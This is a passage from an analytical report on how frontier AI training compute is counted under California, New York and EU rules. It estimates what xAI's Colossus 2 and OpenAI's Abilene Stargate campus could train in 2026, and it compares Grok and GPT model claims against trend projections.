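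New York replaced these rules before they took effect. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has the same counting rule as SB 53. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendment removed the cost condition and the distillation clause. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

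The European Commission has the most detailed rules, although its guidelines are not legally binding. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission generally wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including the compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, even data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count all 100. The annex on counting doesn't mention RL by name, but RL attempts seem to fit this description.

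The Commission doesn't count the training of teacher models or of models that only score outputs. It also excludes safety tests and experiments that help only through what researchers learn from them. Calculations that chips repeat to save memory don't count either, so a developer that estimates compute from its chips' measured speed has to subtract them.

| Rule | Main threshold (FLOP) | RL and fine-tuning | Generating synthetic data | Training the teacher |
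|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's database | None | Included | No stated rule | No stated rule |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | 10^26 | Included | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| RAISE Act as first passed | 10^26 and $100 million | Not mentioned | Not added, but can bring the student under the law | Not added, but can bring the student under the law |
| European Commission | 10^25 | Included | Included unless the data is public | Excluded |

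A developer can make a small model by cutting parts out of a large one and training what remains. Because the small model inherits some of the large model's parameters, the Commission's rule on pre-existing weights seems to count all of the large model's training compute. If the developer instead uses the large model as a teacher, training a new small model on its outputs, none of that compute counts. This difference is odd because the two small models might be equally capable.

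These laws also won't do much to fill the gaps in public datasets. California's law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold, whether or not they release it. But a developer publishes a transparency report only when it deploys a model, and the report doesn't have to include a compute figure. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but those summaries are exempt from public records requests. In the EU, developers must report their compute estimate to the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. It is less clear whether this applies to a teacher model that never leaves the company. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, and training a student model may or may not qualify.

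### One family of models, counted eight ways

A hypothetical example shows how far the totals can diverge. A developer pretrains an internal model with 1 trillion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and never releases it. The developer uses this model as a teacher to generate 20 trillion tokens of text, which takes another 4 × 10^25 FLOP at two FLOP per parameter per token. It then pretrains a student model with 250 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens, including half of the generated text, which takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

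For version 1, the student generates 20 trillion tokens of attempts in RL, and the developer trains it on half of them. Generating the attempts takes 1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the updates take 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. For version 2, the developer goes back to the pretrained student, pretrains it on 10 trillion more tokens (1.5 × 10^25 FLOP), and then does twice as much RL as for version 1 (5 × 10^25 FLOP).

| What is counted | Sum, in units of 10^25 | Total (FLOP) |
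|---|---|---|
| Version 1, pretraining only | 6 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Version 2, new training only | 1.5 + 5 | 6.5 × 10^25 |
| Version 1, pretraining and post-training | 6 + 2.5 | 8.5 × 10^25 |
| Version 2, everything since its first token | 6 + 1.5 + 5 | 1.25 × 10^26 |
| Both versions, with their base counted once | 6 + 2.5 + 1.5 + 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Both versions and the synthetic data | 15 + 4 | 1.9 × 10^26 |
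| The teacher alone | 30 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Both versions, the synthetic data and the teacher | 19 + 30 | 4.9 × 10^26 |

The highest total is eight times the lowest. On the 4–5x trend, training compute takes 16 to 18 months to grow that much.

Only version 2 exceeds the threshold in California's law and New York's amended law. New York's original bill would have covered both versions if their capabilities were similar to the teacher's. In the EU, the Commission would count both versions and the synthetic data as one model with 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP. If another company had taken the pretrained student and done the new training for version 2, that company would have become a provider itself, because the 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP it used would have been well over a third of the original compute. Epoch's database would show 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP as the developer's largest total, less than half the teacher's compute.

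Including experiments would add much more compute. Final training runs took roughly a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. If the invented developer's 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP were also a tenth of its R&D compute, it would have used about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in total. That total exceeds the lowest trend target for December 2026, although the developer's largest single run was less than a tenth of that target.

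### Which total fits which question

Whether a data center is large enough for a run depends on the biggest job that has to run on closely connected chips, even if the resulting model is never released. In the example, that job is training the teacher, which takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP. RL attempts and synthetic data generation matter less here because developers can spread them over several sites. Nesov's projections cover only pretraining, so comparing the projected 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for 2026 with the total compute for a model that used as much RL as pretraining would make the projection look too low by a factor of two.

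Judging whether growth has returned to 4–5x a year requires using the same definition of a training run for every model. Epoch measured the trend on pretraining plus post-training for known models, so that is the natural choice, even though it misses internal teacher models. If RL has grown as fast as xAI's chart suggests, counting only pretraining would barely change the 2023 values but would show much slower growth from 2025 on.

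An estimate of the compute needed to reach a given level of ability should include the compute used to train the teacher model, preferably as a separate figure to avoid double counting. Otherwise, a company trying to match a released model without access to a comparable teacher would budget for far too little compute. Total R&D spending is more useful to investors.

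## xAI's Colossus clusters and the Grok models

xAI had the smallest of the five fleets that Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025, but nearly 90% of its capacity was at two sites in Memphis, Tennessee, so it had less need than its rivals to link distant data centers for a large run. Since then the company has changed owner and name. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026 and in May made it part of a division called SpaceXAI, according to TensorFeed. In October Musk wrote that the division would become SpaceXSI, following President Trump's push for the term "super intelligence", as Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) reported.

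### Colossus 1

xAI began converting a former Electrolux building in Memphis in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the site at 100,000 H100-equivalents that September. By February 2025 it held 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. In July 2025 xAI added 30,000 Blackwell GPUs in GB200 form, which brought the total to 276,000 H100-equivalents and 340 MW of IT power, at a cost of about $12.9 billion. Capacity then fell by a quarter for some weeks in the autumn while xAI replaced air-cooled chillers with cooling towers.

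*xAI's Colossus 2*, a SemiAnalysis report (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), called Colossus 1 the largest single cluster in full operation, excluding Google's linked data centers. The whole site could complete about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 30% of its peak 8-bit throughput. Grok 4, xAI's largest known model, used slightly more than a third of that compute for training.

### Colossus 2 and its power plant in Mississippi

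Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues date the start of Colossus 2 to 7 March 2025, when xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse in Memphis and two neighbouring plots. They counted 119 chillers at the site by 22 August, which provided about 200 MW of cooling, enough for roughly 110,000 GB200 chips. They write that Oracle, the developer Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to build as much.

The warehouse had no visible power supply. Opposition to gas turbines had grown in Memphis, so xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and ran power lines from there. Mississippi's regulators allowed xAI to run turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. Much of the equipment came from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which rents out turbines and expected to have more than 1.1 GW running for xAI's two sites by the second quarter of 2027.

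In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues projected that xAI's data center capacity for a single training cluster would overtake Meta's and Anthropic's within weeks. They expected full-scale training to begin in early 2026 if xAI could raise tens of billions of dollars for the chips. They also warned that chips start running some time after a building is ready, and that proved to be the slow part. By mid-May 2026, a year before Solaris's date, Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, had counted about 59 turbines with 1.3 GW of capacity at Southaven, though Colossus 2 still had no grid power.

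### The gigawatt claim of January 2026

In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operating as the world's first gigawatt training cluster, a claim based on 550,000 Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI publicly disagreed on 19 January, having found about 350 MW of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch wrote that the site was running but would probably not reach 1 GW until May, and that it could not cool 550,000 GPUs at full power even in winter. The May estimate revised Epoch's November 2025 forecast that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of facility power in February.

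The best later evidence comes from the S-1, the document that SpaceX filed before selling shares to the public in June 2026. It lists the chips at Colossus 2 in three groups:

- about 110,000 GB200s, with 210 MW
- 110,000 GB300s, a newer Blackwell version, with 220 MW
- at least 220,000 more GB300s in the next phase, with over 400 MW

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) matches these groups to satellite images. It concludes that the GB200s were running by October 2025, the first GB300s by 6 April 2026 and the rest by 15 June. By those dates, the site had about 110,000 chips and 239 MW of IT power in mid-January, a fifth of the chips and a quarter of the power that Musk claimed. Epoch's 350 MW figure also overstated what was running, because it measured the cooling that xAI had installed, and some of the chips to be cooled were not yet in place.

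SpaceX also wrote in the filing that the two Colossus sites together provided about 1 GW, according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). Since Colossus 1 provided about 300 MW of this, Colossus 2 had at most about 700 MW in May, four months after Musk said it had 1 GW.

The one-gigawatt figure probably described planned capacity. At the S-1's figure of about 1.9 kW of server power per GPU, 550,000 GPUs would draw 1.05 GW. Musk did not report that many in operation until late September, when he counted 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s, according to *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026), a report on the Chinese hardware site 驱动之家.

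Epoch's forecast of May held up well. In April the site had 490 MW of IT power, which is less than 0.7 GW of facility power even with a generous allowance for cooling. In mid-June it had 946 MW of IT power, or about 1.2 GW of facility power at Epoch's usual ratio of 1.3, so it must have passed 1 GW in those ten weeks.

In September, Musk promised 220,000 more GB300s that weekend, 220,000 by the end of November and another 220,000 by the end of December. According to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026), that would bring the total to about 1.44 million GPUs, including Colossus 1. Colossus 2 alone would have 1.21 million, and their servers would need 2.3 GW, but Epoch projects only 1.5 GW of IT power for February 2027, after a third building opens. Mississippi has permitted permanent generators with a capacity of 1.2 GW, but Cleanview found none in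 place in the spring.

Epoch AI's figure for late November, 1.475 million H100-equivalents, equals the capacity of about 580,000 Blackwell GPUs. Musk's schedule called for between 770,000 and 990,000 by then. Epoch may have missed some chips that had arrived, but the gap at the end of November was a factor of 1.7, well outside Epoch's usual margin of 1.3. Epoch noted that month that Colossus 2 was still the largest AI data center in the world.

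### A 100-day run on Colossus 2

Epoch's November figure corresponds to a peak of 2.92 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. With the usual 30% utilisation and 100 days, the whole site would deliver

(2.92 × 10^21) × 0.3 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 7.6 × 10^27 FLOP

The table makes the same calculation for earlier dates and for Epoch's projection.

| Date | H100-equivalents | Whole site, 100 days (FLOP) | Half the site, 100 days (FLOP) |
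|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 278,000 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 7 × 10^26 |
| April 2026 | 556,000 | 2.9 × 10^27 | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 5.7 × 10^27 | 2.9 × 10^27 |
| Late November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 7.6 × 10^27 | 3.8 × 10^27 |
| Early 2027 (projected) | 1,824,000 | 9.4 × 10^27 | 4.7 × 10^27 |

To finish by the end of December 2026, a 100-day run had to start by about 22 September. If the site was still at its June size, the run would have needed 70% of it to reach 4 × 10^27 FLOP, the lowest trend target for December. A run that began in late November would end in March 2027, when the 4–5x trend is at 5.4 × 10^27 to 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP. It could reach that range with the whole site but not with half of it.

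Thirty percent utilisation may also be too high an estimate for xAI. In spring 2026 the operator of its chips called their utilisation embarrassingly low, at 11%, according to ActuIA's *Anthropic rents Colossus 1 for $1.25 billion/month*. At that rate, the whole site would manage 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, and half of it 1.4 × 10^27. A carefully run training job should do better, since an average over all of a company's chips can include idle ones and those serving users. Musk seems to have taken the problem seriously. In December he said that his engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the software for training, RL and inference in C and C++, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Raising utilisation from 11% to 30% would increase training compute as much as having 2.7 times as many chips.

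### Renting the chips to Anthropic and Google

The table also assumes that SpaceXAI can use the whole site, and since June 2026 it can't. On 6 May the company announced that Anthropic would get access to Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 GPUs (SpaceXAI, *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic*, 2026). Two weeks later the S-1 showed that the deal also covered Colossus 2. According to the passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months. The newsletter Robonomics reported in *SpaceX* that a revised filing put the total at about 325,000 GPUs.

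Subtracting the chips at Colossus 1 leaves about 100,000 for Anthropic at Colossus 2. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reports that these are GB200s, so Anthropic has apparently rented most of the group that was running in January. Across both sites it gets roughly 530,000 H100-equivalents, or 44% of the fleet that Epoch thinks it had at the end of 2025.

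Google also signed a contract, which required SpaceX to deliver 110,000 GPUs by 30 September, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. If those GPUs are also at Colossus 2, the two tenants have over a third of the site's November capacity. SpaceXAI would keep about 950,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 4.9 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days if it used all of them for a single run, or 2.4 × 10^27 if it used half. The same chips also have to serve Grok's users and Cursor, a coding-assistant company that SpaceX has acquired.

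The owner of the largest site may prefer to rent it out instead of using it to train the largest model. Projections from satellite images tend to assume that the owner will train the largest model, which was right in early 2025, when xAI had the largest cluster and trained Grok 3 on it. Anthropic's rental payments average about $5.30 per GPU-hour, so using half of Colossus 2 for a 100-day run means giving up about $3.7 billion in possible rent. That is more than seven times what the largest runs of early 2026 cost, by Bengio and colleagues' estimate. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that revenue in SpaceX's AI segment rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $7.56 billion in the third. Three full months of Anthropic's payments come to $3.75 billion, about half of the third-quarter figure.

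Anthropic may not train its largest model in Memphis. Colossus 1 mixes older and newer chips, and when a training run uses both, the faster chips wait for the slower ones at every step. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*, this made the site a poor place to train Grok, and Anthropic is using it for inference. (xAI did train Grok 3 there, before it added the Blackwell chips.) Either side can also end the contract on 90 days' notice. This right begins at signing according to Cape Fear Advisors, but after three months according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Either way, a tenant could lose the chips before finishing a 100-day run.

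Even so, running inference in Memphis lets Anthropic use more of its other chips for training. The contract may therefore make Anthropic's next large run bigger without any of it taking place at Colossus, and counting the cooling units there would not reveal this. The short notice period also benefits SpaceXAI, which could take back the chips in about three months if it wanted them for a larger Grok.

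### Grok 5 and the larger models

Musk said at an investment conference in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the base of Grok 3 and Grok 4, and would handle text, images, video and audio. xAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. On 8 April 2026, Musk said that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. 新智元 notes that he did not say which would become Grok 5. SpaceX wrote more cautiously in the S-1 that Grok 5 was in training at Colossus 2 and that the next generation would have "multiple trillions of parameters".

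The models that SpaceXAI brought out for testing in 2026 were smaller. Grok 4.5, which entered private testing at SpaceX and Tesla in June, has 1.5 trillion parameters. The model then answering most questions on X had only 0.5 trillion, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). Musk also promised a new model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year. Schock's *Grok 4.8* (2026) reported that in September he put Grok 4.8 at 2.5 trillion parameters. It was due to reach some users of the Grok bot in mid-November, but SpaceXAI had not officially released it by 6 December. All three models are smaller than the 3-trillion-parameter base of Grok 4, which came out in 2025.

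SpaceXAI has not published Grok 5's training compute or number of active parameters. A rough estimate can start from Grok 3, which has 3 trillion parameters and was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If a new model activates the same fraction of its parameters and trains on the same amount of data, its pretraining compute grows in proportion to its size. If the data also grows in proportion to size, compute grows with the square of the size. The table gives both results, treating all of Grok 3's compute as pretraining.

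| Model | Parameters, according to Musk | Same data as Grok 3 (FLOP) | Data grows with size (FLOP) | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion | 2.3 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Private testing from June 2026 |
| Grok 4.8 | 2.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^26 | In testing, December 2026 |
| Possible Grok 5 | 6 trillion | 9 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^27 | Unreleased, December 2026 |
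| Possible Grok 5 or successor | 10 trillion | 1.5 × 10^27 | 5.1 × 10^27 | Unreleased, December 2026 |

These figures could easily be too high. The example model in Epoch's 10 GW study used about 6% of its parameters for each token. At that ratio, a 10-trillion-parameter model would have 560 billion active parameters, and training it on 100 trillion tokens would take 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, less than Grok 4 took. Grok 3 was presumably much less sparse than the example model, because even if it had used 10% of its parameters per token, it would have needed about 256 trillion tokens to reach Epoch's compute figure, more than the 200 trillion that Nesov assumes a developer could collect. Alternatively, Epoch's figure for Grok 3 may be too high, which would lower every number in the table.

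If RL used as much compute as pretraining, as in xAI's chart for Grok 4, the figures in the table would double.

The hardware sets an upper limit on Grok 5's training compute. If training ran without a break from 8 April to 10 November, at 30% utilisation, on every chip at Colossus 2 that Anthropic had not rented, it would have used between 8 × 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP, depending on when the later chips arrived. xAI also had six other models in training and many users to serve, so a third of that or less (about 3 × 10^27 FLOP at most) is more plausible.

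On 10 November Musk conceded that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He thought Grok 5 should beat it, perhaps in another two or three months. In September he had given the same estimate for catching up with Anthropic's models and OpenAI's GPT-6. The 4–5x trend reaches 4.7 × 10^27 to 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP in February 2027. If Grok 5 appears then, its pretraining compute would reach the bottom of that range only if it is the 10-trillion-parameter model and matches the table's most generous assumptions for active parameters and data. The 6-trillion-parameter model would fall short even if RL doubled its total compute.

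## OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene

In January 2026, OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, had the computing power of 255,000 H100s, almost as much as the 278,000 at xAI's Colossus 2. It has grown more slowly since, and by late November it had about two-thirds of Colossus 2's computing power. But OpenAI has already released two models trained at least partly in Abilene, so until xAI releases Grok 5, Abilene offers more to compare with the projections than Colossus 2 does.

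### Who builds, owns and uses the campus

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion data center programme involving OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. According to *OpenAI*, an entry in Baxtel's data center directory, Crusoe built the eight buildings on a campus owned by the company Lancium and leases them to Oracle, which runs the computers for OpenAI. OpenAI owns neither the land nor the chips. This arrangement helps outsiders track the project's progress, because Oracle has to answer investors' questions about how much it has delivered.

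Crusoe has said that each building holds 50,000 Blackwell GPUs, which makes 400,000 for the campus. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists 103 MW of IT power per building, or 824 MW in total, and puts the cost of the finished campus at $31.2 billion, or about $78,000 per GPU with the buildings included. The better-known figure of 1.2 GW is facility power, which is nearly one and a half times the IT power. That ratio is high even by the standards of Epoch's database, probably because Texas summers are hot and the site's closed-loop cooling uses less water but more electricity. On-site gas turbines and the grid supply the power.

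In March 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to expand the campus to 2.1 GW, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, and Crusoe found another customer, Microsoft, for the adjacent 900 MW. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* suggests that OpenAI wanted to put newer chips in buildings elsewhere that could accommodate them. This reasoning is plausible because Epoch projects about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power at Abilene and about 2,590 at Stargate's next large campus, in neighbouring Shackelford County.

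The decision affects the largest run possible on one site more than it affects OpenAI's total compute. If the expansion had gone ahead with the same chips as the rest of the campus, Abilene could have done about 9 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, close to the highest trend target for December 2026. Without the expansion, it could do a little over 5 × 10^27 FLOP in the same time.

### Capacity in service through 2026

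The announced schedule had all eight buildings ready by mid-2026, according to TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the campus to pass 1 GW of facility power in July, but its current timeline puts the campus at about 0.6 GW that month.

| Date | Buildings in service | IT power | Facility power (approximate) | H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
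|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 0.15 GW | 127,000 | Crusoe's announcement, satellite image |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 0.3 GW | 255,000 | State building filing, satellite image |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 0.6 GW | 509,000 | Inferred from an Oracle post and satellite images |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 0.9 GW | 764,000 | Oracle's statement to investors |
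| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1.2 GW | 1,019,000 | Extrapolated from the pace of construction |

Epoch AI has revised the estimate in the third row. Its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on 17 April, estimated that the campus had 0.6 GW in operation, because Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in a satellite image from March. On 22 April Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational at Abilene, which could only mean the first two buildings. The next day Epoch AI cut its estimate to 0.3 GW and moved the campus's expected completion from the third quarter to the fourth. Any estimate of what OpenAI could train that spring based on the original figure would have been twice as high as it should have been.

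Oracle's later statements allow a check on the revised dates. On its September earnings call, covered in Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*, co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said that Oracle had delivered 131,000 GPUs at Abilene from June to August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter. That implies about 69,000 for March to May and 200,000 for the two quarters together, which matches what Buildings 3 to 6 should hold by Epoch's count. The timing fits less well. Oracle would have delivered only about 169,000 GPUs by the end of May, when Epoch estimates that 200,000 were in service, so Building 4 was probably still filling up in June.

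The last row is the least certain. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings. Epoch reasoned that Building 8 looked in March 2026 roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, seven months before Building 3 went into service in April. But Epoch's own timeline now says Building 3 entered service in late May, and an eight-month gap would move Building 8 to late November. If Oracle kept delivering at its summer rate, it would have supplied the last 100,000 GPUs by about 9 November. Either way, the campus reached full size four or five months behind the announced schedule, a modest delay for a project of this size.

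The campus went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment, according to The Information, as cited by Cleanview. A projection that counts every day from 24 December would not account for these outages.

On 29 April 2026, OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* that it had already passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029, with more than 3 GW added in the previous 90 days. "Securing" evidently refers to contracts and plans, because the seven Stargate sites in Epoch's review had 0.3 GW in operation that week, all of it at Abilene.

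### Over 250 times GPT-4's cluster

Epoch AI concluded that the campus will have more than 250 times the computing power of GPT-4's cluster. It divided 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s by 7.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, the peak speed of 25,000 A100s. The result is about 267, or about 130 if both speeds are in 16-bit arithmetic.

This ratio compares speeds and doesn't account for how long either machine runs. A 100-day run at 30% utilisation performs nearly as much computation as GPT-4's 95 days at 34% would on the same cluster, so the ratio of training compute is almost the same, at about 250 in 8-bit operations and 125 in 16-bit. At GPT-4's utilisation, the finished campus could repeat GPT-4's training in about 17 hours using 16-bit numbers.

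If a run started on the full campus on 1 November 2026 and ended 100 days later, in February 2027, the 250-fold increase would amount to growth of 4.1x a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, or 3.4x a year in 16-bit operations. So even a run that used all of Abilene would return only to the lower end of the 4–5x trend, and only if the switch to 8-bit counts as growth.

### What the campus could train in 100 days

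The calculation for early 2026 starts from the 100,000 GPUs in the first two buildings. It assumes that one run uses all of them, that each peaks at 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, that training achieves 30% of the peak, and that the run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds) without losing time to outages:

100,000 × (5 × 10^15) × 0.3 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

With 400,000 GPUs and the same assumptions, the finished campus gives four times as much, 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

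| Capacity used | GPUs | 8-bit, 30% utilisation (FLOP) | 16-bit, 30% utilisation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two buildings, early 2026 | 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 6.5 × 10^26 |
| Four buildings, from about June 2026 | 200,000 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| Six buildings, September 2026 | 300,000 | 3.9 × 10^27 | 1.9 × 10^27 |
| Eight buildings, November 2026 | 400,000 | 5.2 × 10^27 | 2.6 × 10^27 |

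The first row is about two and a half times Grok 4's estimated training compute. By coincidence, it matches Nesov's figure for a 2026 model, which Nesov based on H100s and Trainium chips.

Utilisation could change the results a lot. The finished campus would reach 7 × 10^27 FLOP at the 40% that Nesov assumes, but only 1.6 × 10^27 at the 18% of 16-bit peak that the Beam developers measured, which is hardly more than the table gives for the first two buildings. Magouyrk told investors that Oracle's GPU utilisation was 97.9% in the summer quarter, but that figure appears to be the share of Oracle's GPUs that customers had in use or under contract. It can't be the same measure, because no large training run gets anywhere near 98% of its chips' peak speed.

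The size of a run also depends on when it starts. Six buildings were ready on 22 September, the latest start for a 100-day run ending in 2026. If OpenAI had used all six and added the last two on 1 November, the run would have reached 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP, slightly more than the lowest trend target for that month. A run on all eight buildings starting at the end of November would reach 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP when it finished in March 2027, just short of the trend by then. Either run would use all the computing capacity available at Abilene.

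The network should not prevent OpenAI from using the buildings together. Peter Hoeschele, who runs infrastructure at OpenAI, said in an Oracle press release that the two companies first deployed Oracle's Zettascale10 network at Abilene. Oracle is offering it for clusters of up to 800,000 GPUs, twice the number on the campus. That figure is a design target, though, and doesn't show that a single job has ever run across all eight buildings. The largest number of GPUs OpenAI has mentioned for one job is "more than 100,000".

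### Which models OpenAI trained there

OpenAI has said that it trained GPT-5.5, released on 23 April 2026, on GB200 systems at Abilene. Nvidia wrote at the release that it and OpenAI had put the first cluster of 100,000 GPUs in GB200 racks into operation, and that the cluster had completed several large training runs. The first two buildings at Abilene hold the same number of GPUs, so the cluster Nvidia described is very likely the one at Abilene.

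However, "trained" can refer to any stage. In *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, a SemiAnalysis report published the day after the release, Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) claimed that only the post-training (RL) took place on the GB200 cluster. They described GPT-5.5 as the first public model built on a new pretrained base, code-named Spud, and as OpenAI's first increase in pretraining scale since GPT-4.5, but they gave no evidence for where the pretraining took place. OpenAI's statement about Abilene came five days later and did not distinguish between the stages, so it did not settle the matter.

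A remark at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September somewhat supports Kan and colleagues. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that the company had for the first time pretrained on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate data center in Texas (吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*). If so, GPT-5.5 was pretrained on fewer GPUs or somewhere else. It could still have been pretrained at Abilene on, say, 50,000 GPUs in Building 1, unless Clark also meant that OpenAI had never pretrained a model there before.

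The evidence for Astra is better. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, also reported that OpenAI described Astra as its largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Texas site. Magouyrk named Abilene on Oracle's call a week later. OpenAI and Oracle, which owns the chips, therefore agree on the site, and Clark's remark covers the pretraining. None of them said how long the run lasted, so the total compute can't be calculated from the number of GPUs.

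Even so, the construction dates limit what "more than 100,000" GPUs can mean. Abilene had only about 100,000 GPUs in service until the spring. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, after delaying it for extra safety tests, and RL must have followed the pretraining. Most of the pretraining therefore probably ran on between 100,000 and 200,000 GPUs, well below the 300,000 that the campus had by the time the public heard of the model.

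| Model | What the companies have said | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Nvidia: trained on Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and GB200s | The sites |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Nvidia: trained and served entirely on GB200s | The site |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | OpenAI: trained at Abilene on GB200s | Where the pretraining took place |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI: more than 100,000 GPUs at Stargate in Texas; Oracle: Abilene | Exact number of GPUs, length of the run |

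The first two entries come from a separate post by Nvidia. Abilene is an obvious candidate for both, but Microsoft and other cloud companies also had GB200s.

The timeline also limits how much computation OpenAI could have done at Abilene before GPT-5.5 came out. By then, Building 1 had been in service for 209 days and Building 2 for 120. Running without a pause at 30% of 8-bit peak, the two could have completed about 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP. That total includes every job on the site, including any work on the two earlier models. The true figure must be a good deal lower because of the winter outages and because RL usually achieves lower utilisation.

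Estimating how far below that ceiling GPT-5.5 falls requires assumptions about its parameter count and the number of training tokens, neither of which OpenAI has published. If the model has 500 billion active parameters and was trained on 100 trillion tokens, the usual formula gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, which 100,000 GB200 GPUs would finish in 23 days at 30% utilisation. With twice the parameters and twice the tokens, the same cluster would need 93 days. An estimate as exact as 16 days on 112,000 chips would therefore mostly reflect its author's assumptions, and if Kan and colleagues are right, the run did not take place on those chips.

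### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

If OpenAI did pretrain GPT-5.5 elsewhere and use Abilene for RL, Abilene supplied only part of the model's training compute. At the end of 2025, the campus held about 15% of the computing capacity OpenAI used, which Epoch estimates at 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If that capacity triples in 2026, the finished campus will make up about a fifth of it.

The most important other sites for a very large run are probably Microsoft's two Fairwater data centers, near Atlanta and in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. According to Epoch AI, Atlanta had 636 MW of IT power and 769,000 H100-equivalents in late November. That is enough for 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, on the same assumptions as for Abilene. Together, the two sites could do 9.2 × 10^27 FLOP, near the top of the trend range for December 2026, if OpenAI had both to itself and could link them.

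OpenAI almost certainly doesn't have the Atlanta site to itself, because Microsoft has its own models to train and cloud customers to serve. Epoch AI calls the Wisconsin site "OpenAI/Microsoft's Fairwater data center", which is good reason to include it among OpenAI's options, but the name doesn't indicate what share OpenAI will get.

Wisconsin is the larger project, with 3.3 GW of facility power and about 5 million H100-equivalents planned. In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast a first phase in March 2026 and a total cost of more than $100 billion. A year later the site was not yet among Epoch's five largest, so it was still smaller than Atlanta. Its completion date has slipped from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028. The delay weakens Epoch's case that companies will keep training on single sites until late 2027, which rested partly on Wisconsin having twice the capacity the largest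 run would need by then.

### The other Stargate campuses

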